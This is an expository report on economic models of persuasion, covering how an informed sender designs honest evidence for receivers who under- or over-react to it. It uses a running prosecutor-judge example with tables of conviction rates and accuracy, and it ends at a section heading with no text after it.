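# Whether a capable persuader can anticipate and neutralize a receiver's protective biases

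## How a sender persuades by choosing evidence, and what makes a bias protective

Economists use "persuasion" to mean trying to change what someone does by controlling what they learn. A sender chooses the evidence, and a receiver looks at it and acts. A drug company designing a trial is a sender, and so is an online marketplace that shows merchants a fraud score before they ship an order. The sender usually has a stake in the receiver's decision, and their interests may differ.

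Much of the theory assumes a receiver who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires, but many people give new evidence too little weight or distrust whoever supplies it. Either habit can frustrate a sender who expects a rational receiver, so some human errors look like a defence against manipulation. A very capable adviser, human or artificial, could presumably know about these errors and plan around them. To judge how much protection would remain, we first need to know what a sender can achieve with a receiver who makes no errors.

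### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard baseline model, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), is set in a courtroom. A prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both start from the same prior, the probability of guilt before any evidence, which is p = 0.25 in this report's running example (0.3 in the original). Because the two errors are equally bad to the judge, she convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. This is her action threshold, t, and by convention she convicts when the probability equals t.

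The prosecutor can influence the judge only by designing the investigation, which means choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The design determines how often the investigation produces an incriminating report when the defendant is guilty, and how often it does so when the defendant is innocent. The law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome honestly, and the judge knows the design. When the report arrives, she uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the probability of that report under guilt and under innocence, which gives the correct posterior, ν.

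If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, since 0.25 is below 0.5, and she is right 75% of the time. If he runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the guilty quarter and makes no mistakes. He can double that conviction rate by making the investigation somewhat blunt. His best design incriminates every guilty defendant and also one innocent defendant in three. Out of 100 defendants:

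| | Incriminating report: judge convicts | Clearing report: judge acquits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 guilty | 25 | 0 |
| 75 innocent | 25 | 50 |

A judge who sees an incriminating report knows that it concerns one of 50 defendants, 25 of whom are guilty. So ν = 25/50 = 0.5, which is just high enough that she convicts. A clearing report always concerns an innocent defendant, so in that case ν = 0. Half of all defendants are convicted although only a quarter are guilty, and the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor did and why.

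The prosecutor cannot push the conviction rate above one half, because correct posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior. Here, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility. If incriminating reports arrive with frequency c and each must raise the judge's probability of guilt to at least t, then c × t cannot exceed the prior p, so c is at most p/t, or one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any set of posteriors averaging to the prior can be produced by some investigation, so Bayes' rule puts no other limit on the prosecutor. His best investigation leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits, since he could have used any remaining suspicion to win more convictions. It leaves her exactly indifferent when she convicts, since a posterior above 0.5 would be more proof than he needed.

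Because of that indifference, the evidence doesn't help her. In the table she is right about 25 guilty and 50 innocent defendants, or 75%, the same as with no evidence. A clearing report leads her to acquit, as she would have done anyway. After an incriminating report, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so acquitting would serve her just as well as convicting. She learns a good deal about individual defendants, but her verdicts are no more accurate on average, and the whole gain from the information goes to the prosecutor.

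### Why the sender has to tie his own hands

All this depends on the prosecutor committing, before he knows the facts, to how his reports will depend on them. If he instead learned the truth first and could then say anything, a situation economists call cheap talk, he would call every defendant guilty. The judge would ignore him, and nobody would be convicted. If he could withhold evidence but not forge it, a rational judge would hold his silence against him.

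Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is less unusual than it sounds. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals refuse to publish trials that were not registered in advance. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale decides how much employers will learn about its students before any exam takes place. The model is still useful when the sender cannot commit, because it gives an upper bound on what the sender could gain from any other form of communication with the same Bayesian receiver.

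Commitment can also be partial. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) models a sender who announces a reporting plan, then learns the facts and may privately choose a different plan. The message comes from the announced plan with probability ρ and otherwise from the revised one. If the sender can freely misreport, a prosecutor who gets to revise will send the incriminating report about every defendant. With the running numbers, the judge convicts on that report only if it is sent about no more than a third of innocent defendants, so she stops convicting altogether as soon as the chance of revision, 1 − ρ, exceeds one third.

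Lizzeri and his co-authors also put people in these roles, and one of their treatments replicates the courtroom game. Senders and receivers both responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but some senders behaved as if they had no commitment and so failed to exploit it. In theory, senders with full commitment should convey the same amount of information whether or not the rules let them misreport. In the experiment, they conveyed more when the rules forbade misreporting. A skilled prosecutor can reach the 50% conviction rate; some participants in that role fell short of it, but a more capable sender might not.

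### Receivers who move only part of the way

The judge so far has always moved the full distance from her prior to the correct posterior. A conservative updater covers only part of it:

biased posterior = (1 − λ)p + λν

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is her responsiveness. At λ = 1 she is Bayesian, and at λ = 0 no evidence moves her. Somebody who starts at 0.25, sees evidence that ought to take her to 0.75, and has λ = 0.6 stops at 0.55. She acts on 0.55. (Anyone going on to the literature should check the notation: Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, write α for λ, while Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, write α for 1 − λ.)

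The formula is a simplification that theorists favour partly because it is easy to handle. Azrieli and Das add that it has axiomatic foundations and preserves the averaging rule. If the correct posteriors average to p, so do the biased ones, because mixing each of them with p doesn't change the average. A conservative judge therefore has no overall lean towards guilt or innocence, but she updates too little in both directions. She also never becomes certain. After seeing conclusive proof of innocence, she still holds a belief in guilt of (1 − λ) × 0.25, which will matter once the prosecutor can send more than one report.

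Experiments have long found under-reaction. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards called it conservatism in human information processing, and Azrieli and Das, citing a 2019 review by the economist Daniel Benjamin, treat it as well documented. Pan and colleagues link the same formula to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves. In their marketplace example, two merchants see the same fraud warning, and one treats it as strong evidence while the other stays close to the earlier guess.

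People also err in the other direction. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a widely used updating rule, due to the economist David Grether, that weights the prior and the evidence separately. Researchers use it to capture both over-inference and under-inference. It also covers base-rate neglect, in which people attend too little to how common something was to begin with, and the studies de Clippel and Zhang cite find that error among real judges. Reviewing earlier experiments on strategic communication, Lizzeri and colleagues likewise report that receivers are often too trusting when senders can say anything, and not suspicious enough when senders keep quiet. So λ is best treated as varying with the person and the setting, which means neither a sender nor a receiver can rely on a single human value.

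### When a bias protects

Some mistakes in reasoning make a person easier to manipulate, and others make them harder to manipulate. De Clippel and Zhang show this with two extremes. A sender does best with a gullible receiver, who adopts whatever belief he suggests, and worst with a stubborn one, who never updates. The prosecutor gets nothing from a stubborn judge, even though she is less rational than a Bayesian judge.

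A protective bias is a departure from Bayesian reasoning that lowers a self-interested sender's gain or improves the receiver's decisions. Either effect is enough, because a bias can hurt the sender without helping the receiver. The stubborn judge, for example, denies the prosecutor every conviction, but she is right 75% of the time, the same as the Bayesian judge he manipulates.

Other biases help the person who has them. De Clippel and Zhang consider a firm that decides how much to reveal about a product to a customer who, on average, would be better off not buying. With a Bayesian customer, the firm recommends the product whenever its quality for her exceeds the lowest cutoff at which a recommendation still persuades her, so she buys too often. If a bias shifts her beliefs towards an unfavourable view of the product, a recommendation at that cutoff no longer convinces her, and the firm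 has to raise the cutoff. Her actual average payoff rises with the strength of the bias until she buys exactly when she should. Past that point she turns down products she would have liked, and if the bias is strong enough, the firm cannot sell to her at all.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. A judge who over-infers might treat evidence that favours guilt three to one as if it favoured guilt nine to one. The prosecutor can then persuade her with much weaker evidence. He wins convictions against about 68% of defendants, and she is right only 57% of the time, much less often than if she refused to listen. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds that direction also matters when the state of the world has two connected dimensions and a naive receiver misjudges the connection. The sender benefits if the receiver overestimates how often their interests coincide, but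 the receiver gains at the sender's expense if he underestimates it.

Even conservative updating is not protective in every game. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who wants the same action whatever the facts, like the prosecutor, never does better when the receiver is more conservative. But this does not hold for every sender. In their counterexample, an employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager who is deciding whether to launch a venture and who should run it. Abe wants the job only if the venture is a good one, but if the news is too good, the manager will give the job to Bob. With a Bayesian manager, Abe has to make his report less precise to keep his chance at the job, and his expected payoff is 0.25. With a slightly conservative manager (λ = 0.9), he can be more accurate without losing the job to Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

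The origin of the bias also matters. An accidental bias is one that people happen to have, and nobody designed the average person's λ to fit the senders that person will meet. A court rule that demands corroboration can restrain the same prosecutor, but somebody chose it for that purpose and can tighten it when it stops working.

### What it would mean to neutralize a bias

An unaware sender treats the receiver as Bayesian. An unaware prosecutor aims for a posterior of exactly 0.5, so any judge with λ below 1 stays below her threshold and acquits everyone. Against him, even slight conservatism appears to protect the judge completely. A bias should therefore be tested against an informed sender, who knows the receiver's updating rule and designs the evidence for it.

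Adapting in this way need not involve lying. The informed prosecutor reports every result honestly but changes the investigation, so rules against false statements would not catch him. (Exaggeration becomes a separate tactic where senders can misreport and receivers discount what they hear.) He also does not need to correct the bias by teaching the judge to update properly. De Clippel and Zhang take the receiver's updating rule as given, and their sender works with it. The judge may keep under-reacting to evidence and still convict more or less as the prosecutor would like.

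How far he gets depends on what counts as neutralizing, and the word has three meanings worth keeping apart:

- **Influence restored.** The sender can again bring about the action he wants at least some of the time, where an unaware sender would have failed.
- **Full Bayesian gain restored.** He does as well as he would against a Bayesian receiver. For the prosecutor that means convicting 50% of defendants.
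- **Receiver's benefit removed.** The receiver decides no better than a Bayesian would when facing the same sender. For the judge that means being right 75% of the time.

The prosecutor can restore influence with one report strong enough to move the judge's sluggish belief over the threshold. Recovering the full gain is harder because the budget limits how often strong reports can arrive. A report that produces a correct posterior of ν can arrive at most p/ν of the time, so a prosecutor who uses a single report will convict less often when the judge requires stronger evidence.

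The judge may gain what the prosecutor loses. Her errors are the innocent defendants she convicts and the guilty ones she acquits. As long as she still convicts every guilty defendant, her accuracy is 1.25 minus the conviction rate, so each percentage point drop in the conviction rate raises her accuracy by one point. In that range, she benefits whenever he falls short of his full gain. This no longer holds when λ is so low that no evidence can persuade her to convict. She then acquits the guilty too, the prosecutor gets no convictions, and her accuracy is back at 75%.

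## Stronger evidence for a receiver who under-reacts

An informed prosecutor facing a conservative judge works backwards from the belief she will act on. She convicts when her biased posterior reaches the threshold:

(1 − λ)p + λν ≥ t

Rearranging gives the lowest correct posterior that will do:

ν* = p + (t − p)/λ

The judge's belief has to move by t − p before she convicts, but it moves only a share λ of the distance the evidence warrants. The evidence therefore has to warrant a move of (t − p)/λ.

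If λ = 0.5, p = 0.25 and t = 0.5, then ν* = 0.25 + 0.25/0.5 = 0.75. The prosecutor therefore needs reports that would make a Bayesian 75% sure of guilt. The conservative judge moves half the way from 0.25 to 0.75, reaches 0.5, and convicts. The unaware prosecutor's report would move a Bayesian to 0.5, but it moves the conservative judge only to 0.375, so he never wins a conviction.

The prosecutor can produce these stronger reports at most p/ν* of the time, which is now one third, down from one half with a Bayesian judge. To reach one third, the prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in nine. Out of 300 defendants, 75 of them guilty, it incriminates the 75 and another 25 who are innocent. A guilty defendant is now nine times as likely to be incriminated as an innocent one, up from three times with a Bayesian judge.

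He has no reason to depart from ν* in either direction. As Pan and colleagues explain, a report above the cutoff wins the same conviction but uses up more of the prior, while a report below it uses up some of the prior without winning one. In the case they plot, the prior is also 0.25, but the threshold is 0.6 and λ is 0.7. ν* is again 0.75 and the success rate is again one third. The same investigation can therefore be optimal for a fairly responsive judge with a high threshold and a less responsive judge with a lower one.

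### When no single report is enough

No evidence can push a correct posterior above 1. Setting ν* = 1 and solving for λ gives the least responsive judge whom a single report can still persuade:

λ_min = (t − p)/(1 − p)

In the running example this is 0.25/0.75, or one third. A judge with λ = 1/3 convicts only on conclusive proof. A judge with λ = 0.3 puts the probability of guilt at 0.475 after seeing conclusive proof, and so acquits.

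The limit depends on the decision as well as the person. Suppose the judge thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so her threshold was 0.9. Then λ_min would rise to about 0.87, and no single report could persuade a judge who goes 80% of the way, which is a mild bias by most standards. If the prior were 0.45 and the threshold 0.5, λ_min would be only 0.09, and almost anyone could be persuaded. So conservatism blocks persuasion mostly when the claim starts out unlikely or the action requires near certainty.

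Everything here assumes one investigation and one result. Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that this restriction matters much more for non-Bayesian receivers than for Bayesian ones.

The existence of a limit also depends on the linear formula, under which the judge never becomes certain. Grether's rule instead models under-reaction by raising the strength of the evidence to a power β below 1. With β = 0.5, the judge treats nine-to-one evidence as if it were three-to-one. She needs nine-to-one evidence to convict, the same as the linear judge with λ = 0.5. If β falls to 0.25, she needs 81-to-one evidence, which the prosecutor can supply, and he still wins convictions against about 26% of defendants. However small β gets, sufficiently strong evidence persuades her, because conclusive proof makes her certain.

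Extreme stubbornness either stops a sender or just makes him work harder, depending on which description fits people better. That is an empirical question. Psychologists have reported an aversion to extreme beliefs, which suggests some kind of ceiling. It is hard to imagine somebody staying at 47.5% after seeing proof she accepts as conclusive, but easier if she doubts the proof's source.

The form of the bias affects the sender's best design as well as the ceiling. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, study persuasion with a receiver who may distort both her prior and the evidence. They find that distorting the prior makes no qualitative difference to the best design, but the curvature of the distortion applied to the evidence matters a lot, changing which facts the sender reveals in full. A sender who knows only that a receiver under-reacts would therefore still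 need to learn how she distorts the evidence.

### What the prosecutor loses and the judge gains

The formulas in the second and third columns below come from Pan and colleagues. We calculated the judge's accuracy from the running example, assuming the prosecutor knows λ.

| Responsiveness λ | Correct posterior needed, ν* | Defendants convicted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
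| 0.75 | 0.58 | 43% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33% | 92% |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 25% | 100% |
| below 1/3 | none suffices | 0% | 75% |

The informed prosecutor regains influence when λ is at least one third, but he regains his full Bayesian gain only when λ is 1. Between those values, the judge still benefits, because the prosecutor can win back convictions only by telling her more about who is guilty, which improves her verdicts.

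At λ = 0.5, a prosecutor who is unaware of the judge's bias wins no convictions, and the judge is right only 75% of the time. If he doesn't adapt to her bias, it only wastes evidence. When he learns about it, his conviction rate rises to one third and, surprisingly, she benefits too, because she is now right 92% of the time. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, cite results of this kind as cases where a receiver's non-Bayesian updating draws more information out of a sender, and they stress that the benefit depends on the strategic interaction.

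The judge's gain can also be explained in terms of the standard of proof. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for linear updating rules of this kind, the sender's problem is identical to persuading a Bayesian receiver who has different payoffs. For the prosecutor's purposes, the judge with λ = 0.5 is a Bayesian who convicts only when the probability of guilt reaches 0.75, as she would if she thought convicting an innocent person three times as bad as freeing a guilty one. She doesn't weigh the errors that way, but her under-reaction has the same effect as committing to a strict standard. Someone who wanted accurate verdicts and knew that this prosecutor was designing the evidence would do well to make that commitment.

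But a judge with an accidental bias doesn't choose the standard it sets. At λ = 0.34, she is right more than 99% of the time, and at λ = 0.33 she is back to 75%, so the protection is greatest just above the value of λ at which it disappears. Under Grether's rule, by contrast, her accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as β shrinks and drops only if she ignores evidence altogether.

### The general method

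De Clippel and Zhang's method covers conservative updating and any other rule under which the receiver's final belief depends only on the correct posterior and the prior. They call the function that turns the correct posterior into the final belief a distortion function. For the conservative judge, it is (1 − λ)p + λν. Grether's rule also has one, as do some models of wishful thinking and confirmation bias. An updating rule qualifies when a message's effect depends only on how likely that message was in each possible state of the world, relative to the other states. The message's wording can't matter, and neither can the other messages that might have arrived instead.

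Given a distortion function, the sender can keep working with correct posteriors, which he controls, and rewrite his payoffs. For each correct posterior, he works out what the receiver will believe, what she will then do, and what that is worth to him. For the prosecutor facing a judge with λ = 0.5, the payoff is 0 at every correct posterior below 0.75 and 1 at 0.75 or above.

The rest of the procedure is the same one Kamenica and Gentzkow use for Bayesian receivers, which economists call concavification. We plot the rewritten payoff against the correct posterior and stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. The string's height at the prior is the most the sender can get, and he should aim for the posteriors where the string touches the graph on either side of the prior. In the judge's case, the string rises in a straight line from 0 at posterior 0 to 1 at posterior 0.75, then stays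 flat. At the prior of 0.25, its height is 0.25/0.75, or one third. For a Bayesian judge, the string would reach 1 at posterior 0.5, so its height at the prior would be one half.

De Clippel and Zhang extend the method to a sender who is unsure which rule the receiver follows. He averages his payoffs over the possible rules before stretching the string. Suppose half of all judges are Bayesian, half have λ = 0.5, and the prosecutor can't tell them apart. Reports worth 0.5 would arrive half the time and convince only the Bayesian judges, for a conviction rate of 25%. Reports worth 0.75 would arrive a third of the time and convince every judge, for a conviction rate of 33%. He chooses the stronger reports in order to convince the conservative judges, and the Bayesian judges, like the conservative ones, are then right 92% of the time. If more than two thirds of judges were Bayesian, he would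 do better to use the weaker reports and give up on convincing the conservative judges, and every judge's accuracy would fall to 75%.

The method doesn't cover some errors, such as correlation neglect, in which a receiver treats pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. De Clippel and Zhang cite work by Levy, de Barreda and Razin showing that a sender can get close to his ideal outcome with such a receiver by splitting a message into enough correlated parts. A receiver could easily have both this bias and conservatism, and the judge's formula doesn't apply to her.

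### Why the sender's aims matter

Abe, the employee who did better with a slightly conservative manager, illustrates a general result. De Clippel and Zhang consider all updating rules whose distortion functions are one-to-one, meaning that different correct posteriors always lead to different final beliefs. For any two such rules, neither is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. Bayes' rule is one of these rules, so whether a sender does better with a Bayesian receiver or a biased one depends on the problem.

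This is because the sender may also care about the facts. The receiver's biased posterior determines what she does, and the correct posterior determines what her action is worth to him. Two different updating rules pair these posteriors differently, and each pairing will be more useful to the sender under some set of payoffs. The prosecutor wants to convict whatever the facts, so the correct posterior doesn't affect how much he values a conviction. Conservatism then only shrinks the range of beliefs he can produce in the judge, so it never helps him.

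The same formula sets a ceiling on the correct posterior in Abe's case. His manager starts at 0.5 and will hand the job to Bob if her belief in the venture goes above 0.8. With λ = 0.9, the ceiling rises from 0.8 to 0.5 + 0.3/0.9, or about 0.83, so Abe can provide more accurate evidence and still keep the job. The manager also benefits, because Abe runs a bad venture in 10% of cases when she is slightly conservative, compared with 12.5% when she is Bayesian.

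The customer who benefits from a bias against a product is more like the judge, except that quality comes in degrees. As a numerical example of de Clippel and Zhang's model, suppose that the product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that keeping her money is worth 0.6. The product is worth only 0.5 on average, so she won't buy it without information. Because her starting estimate is unfavourable to the product, plain conservatism counts as an unfavourable bias. The firm again sets the lowest cutoff at which its recommendation still persuades her.

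| Responsiveness λ | Firm recommends above | Chance she buys | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 or lower | never | 0% | 0.60 |

A Bayesian customer ends up no better off than if she had never heard of the product. The ideal responsiveness here is λ = 1/3. Below that, a customer's gain shrinks gradually, whereas the judge's would drop to zero immediately. The best λ depends on the price and the spread of quality, so a person with a fixed λ will be well protected in some shops and poorly protected in others.

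These examples come from the 2020 working paper. De Clippel and Zhang's 2022 version in the *Journal of Political Economy* keeps the general method and the ranking of updating rules, and also covers when persuasion harms the receiver.

### A third action complicates the picture

The judge can only convict or acquit, but Pan and colleagues built an example with three actions, in which the receiver sometimes does better when the sender understands her and sometimes worse. The prior probability that the claim is true is 0.1. The receiver gets 0 from doing nothing. A cautious action gives her 4 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and a bold action gives her 54 if true and −51 if false. She does nothing when her belief that the claim is true is below 0.2, takes the cautious action between 0.2 and 0.5, and takes the bold one from 0.5 up. The sender gets 2 from the cautious action and 10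 from the bold one, whether or not the claim is true.

A sender who thinks the receiver is Bayesian aims for the bold action. He sends reports that would raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.5, which arrive 20% of the time. If λ = 0.2, such a report raises her belief only to 0.18, so she does nothing and both get a payoff of 0. An informed sender knows he can't induce the bold action, so he aims for the cautious one. That requires reports that would raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.6, which arrive one time in six, and the receiver's average payoff is 1/3. So far this resembles the judge example.

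At λ = 1/3, the result reverses. The unaware sender's reports move her belief to about 0.23, so she takes the cautious action with stronger evidence than it requires. Her average payoff is 0.30. The informed sender again sees that he can't get the bold action, but also that reports worth 0.4 are enough for the cautious one. He therefore weakens his evidence, which raises his payoff from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers hers to 0.25.

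A sender who doesn't know the receiver's λ may aim for an action he can't induce, and so give stronger evidence than he needs for the action she does take. The receiver benefits from this extra evidence, which the sender could reduce if he knew her λ. Pan and colleagues conclude that a sender's ignorance can either help or hurt the receiver.

Their two cases are the rows for 1/3 and 0.2 below. The other rows apply the same payoffs to other values of λ.

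| Responsiveness λ | Action the informed sender induces | Informed sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff, informed sender | Receiver's payoff, unaware sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | bold | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | bold | 1.11 | 4.83 | 0.30 |
| 4/9 | bold | 1.00 | 5.40 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | cautious | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | cautious | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1/9 | cautious | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
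| below 1/9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each action has its own λ_min, which is 4/9 for the bold action. As λ falls towards 4/9, the sender has to supply better and better evidence until he is telling the receiver everything. Just below 4/9 he gives up on the bold action, and the receiver's payoff drops from 5.40 to about 0.19. As λ falls further, her payoff rises again because he has to supply better evidence for the cautious action.

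Between λ = 1/4 and λ = 4/9, the receiver does worse than a Bayesian would against the same informed sender, so her bias is neutralized in the third sense, that it no longer benefits her. Yet the sender also gains much less than he would from a Bayesian. At λ = 1/3, he earns 0.5 rather than 2. A bias can therefore deprive the sender of most of his gain and still leave the receiver worse off. The judge's gain from the prosecutor's losses was specific to the courtroom example and its payoffs.

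### A floor under the receiver's losses

The sender can't design evidence that leaves a conservative updater worse off on average than she would be with no message. Pan and colleagues prove this for every λ and any number of actions.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for one message. Suppose the message makes her drop her default action for a new one. Let A(q) stand for the expected advantage of the new action over the default when the claim has probability q. Expected payoffs change in a straight line with probability, so her perceived advantage is a mixture:

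A(biased posterior) = (1 − λ)A(p) + λA(ν)

She switched, so the left side is at least 0. The default was her best choice at the prior, so A(p) is at most 0. A(ν) must therefore be at least 0, which means the new action is at least as good as the default under the correct posterior. A conservative updater needs stronger evidence than a Bayesian to switch, so any evidence that convinces her would also convince a Bayesian to prefer the new action to the default. Her mistakes are not moving, or not moving far enough.

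The proof assumes that the receiver's prior is correct and that she knows how the sender generates his evidence. If she starts out too confident in the claim, staying close to her prior leaves her too confident. If the sender can forge reports, the correct posterior differs from the one the report appears to warrant.

Within those assumptions, the floor also holds against a principal who wants to hurt the receiver and controls her options. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies this case. The receiver privately sees some evidence. The principal knows how she updates but not what she saw. He offers her a menu of actions with whatever payoffs he likes, and she may decline the menu. If she under-reacts, no menu can bring her average payoff below what she gets by declining, but if she over-reacts, he can make her expected loss as large as he wants.

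Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of how over-reaction goes wrong. A person starts with a belief of 0.5 that a claim is true. She can take an action that pays 20 if the claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so she should act only if her belief is above 0.6. She then sees evidence that warrants a belief of 9/16 (about 0.56). A Bayesian would decline, but someone who over-reacts and moves to 5/8 accepts, at an expected loss of nearly 2. She would still accept if the stakes were a thousand times larger, because her belief would be the same.

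Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this asymmetry could explain why under-reaction is so common, and they quote Benjamin's verdict that it is "by far the dominant direction of bias". That verdict applies to experiments that state the prior and the quality of the evidence. They also note that in surveys, professional forecasters, households and investors over-react to news. The same person might do both. Someone who is unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, and guesses that it is moderate, will over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. An informed sender facing such a receiver would look for weak evidence that she over-reacts to instead of supplying nine-to-one evidence, so the floor would no longer hold.

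More informative evidence can leave even a steady under-reacter worse off. Whitmeyer keeps the same action and threshold and gives the person λ = 0.5. One source of information produces correct posteriors of 0 or 3/4. When the correct posterior is 3/4, she moves to 5/8 and acts, and her average payoff is 5. A second, strictly more informative source produces correct posteriors of 0, 5/8 or 7/8, each a third of the time. At 5/8 she should act, but she only moves to 9/16 and doesn't, so her average payoff falls to about 4.6. The judge's improvement at λ = 0.5 therefore came partly from the amount of information and partly from tailoring, because the prosecutor made sure that every incriminating report was strong enough for her to use.

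The floor is also low, because it guarantees the receiver only what she would have had with no adviser, which may be far less than a good adviser could give her. In Pan and colleagues' three-action example, an honest adviser who always revealed the truth would be worth 5.4 to a Bayesian. When the receiver with λ = 1/3 is told that the claim is true, her belief in it rises only to 0.4 and she takes the cautious action, so the same adviser is worth 0.4 to her.

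## Repeated and staged evidence for a receiver who under-reacts

So far the prosecutor has had only one investigation, but most persuaders can run another test, send a reminder, or stop as soon as the receiver is convinced. Azrieli and Das call this sequential persuasion. The sender picks an investigation, both sides see the result, and the sender then either stops or picks another based on the results so far.

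Extra rounds don't help the prosecutor against a Bayesian judge. Whatever sequence he plans, her final beliefs still average to the prior, and a single investigation could have produced the same final beliefs with the same probabilities, so his limit stays at 50%. Once a report has proved a defendant innocent, her belief in guilt is 0 and no later report can raise it.

The conservative judge's probability of guilt never reaches 0. With λ = 0.5, proof of innocence lowers it only from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the prosecutor now knows the defendant is innocent.

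Of the 300 defendants in the previous section, his best single investigation clears 200. He now orders a follow-up on those 200, with a test that would always incriminate a guilty person and incriminates one innocent person in 49. The judge treats her last belief as her new prior. Starting from 0.125, an incriminating result warrants a belief of 0.875, she goes half the way, and that puts her at 0.5. She convicts. All 200 are innocent, so the follow-up adds about four convictions and every one is wrong. The conviction rate rises from 0.333 to about 0.347, and her accuracy falls from 91.7% to 90.3%. (These figures apply Azrieli and Das's updating procedure to their courtroom example; they prove that a gain exists without computing this one.)

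The prosecutor is honest throughout, and the judge knows the error rate of both tests. But she gives the proof of innocence only half the weight it deserves, and the prosecutor uses the second test to exploit her remaining suspicion.

### Smaller steps, and more of them

Splitting the evidence also helps when the prosecutor wants to raise the judge's belief in guilt. With a single report, the judge with λ = 0.5 needs evidence that favours guilt nine to one. If she instead gets two reports that each favour guilt three to one, the first warrants a move from 0.25 to 0.5, but she moves only to 0.375. From there the second warrants a move to 0.643, but she moves only to 0.509, which is still slightly above her threshold. The second report could therefore be slightly weaker, because the two together need to favour guilt by only about 8.3 to one. This lets the prosecutor incriminate 12% of innocent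 defendants rather than 11%.

Repetition matters most for the least responsive judges. When λ = 0.3, conclusive proof raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.475, just short of what she needs to convict, and a second showing raises it to 0.63. When λ = 0.1, she needs four showings to convict. A judge below the cutoff λ_min, whom no single showing could persuade, is therefore protected only if the sender presents evidence once.

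The prosecutor has no reason to stop at two steps. Imagine a long run of very weak tests, each only slightly more likely to incriminate a guilty defendant than an innocent one, which he ends the moment the judge is ready to convict. With a guilty defendant the results trend towards guilt, and she gets there eventually. With an innocent one her belief usually sinks towards 0, but sometimes a run of bad luck carries it over the threshold first. As the tests become weaker and more numerous, the share of innocent defendants convicted approaches

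[(1 − p)^(−k) − 1] / [(1 − t)^(−k) − 1], where k = 2/λ − 1

This comes from treating the judge's belief as a continuous random walk, and it is not in Azrieli and Das. At λ = 1 it gives one third, which matches the Bayesian case.

| Responsiveness λ | Convicted, one message | Convicted, many weak tests | Right verdicts, one message | Right verdicts, many weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
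| 0.75 | 43% | 46% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 92% | 85% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 33% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 31% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 25% | 75% | almost 100% |

A patient prosecutor regains his influence at every λ above 0, and part of his lost gain. The judge still keeps much of her benefit. When λ is below 1/3, she is much better off if the prosecutor persists than if he gives up, because she learns enough to convict the guilty only if he persists.

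The sender can do better than weak tests of this kind. At λ = 0.5 he can reach about 41% with tests that nearly always come back mildly incriminating and occasionally prove innocence. The best plan is unknown. Concavification, the string-over-the-graph method, requires each correct posterior to lead to one biased belief, but with several messages the same posterior can lead to different ones. Azrieli and Das give an example with a prior of 0.5, λ = 0.5, and two tests that are each right 75% of the time. If the results conflict, a Bayesian ends at 0.5 in either order, while the conservative updater ends at 0.491 if the favourable result came first and 0.509 if it came last. The sender therefore has to track the receiver's belief as well as his own, which makes planning hard even in a courtroom with two verdicts.

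Azrieli and Das prove an upper limit on the conviction rate. When the defendant is innocent, no sequence of honest tests can raise the judge's belief in guilt on average, so the average stays at or below 0.25. The belief can therefore reach 0.5, the threshold for conviction, for at most half of innocent defendants. Even if every guilty defendant is convicted, the conviction rate is at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

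The same argument applied to odds shows that the prosecutor can't do better against a conservative judge than against a Bayesian one, which that bound alone leaves open. For an innocent defendant, honest evidence never raises a Bayesian's odds of guilt on average. The conservative judge's new belief is a mixture of her old one and the Bayesian one, and the odds of a mixture are never higher than the same mixture of the odds. So her odds, which start at one to three, can't rise on average either. They can reach one to one for at most a third of innocent defendants, so the overall conviction rate is at most 0.25 + 0.75/3, or 50%. This holds for any λ and any number of messages. In the courtroom, staging therefore moves the prosecutor back towards his Bayesian gain but not past it.

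### When the sender wants the highest belief he can get

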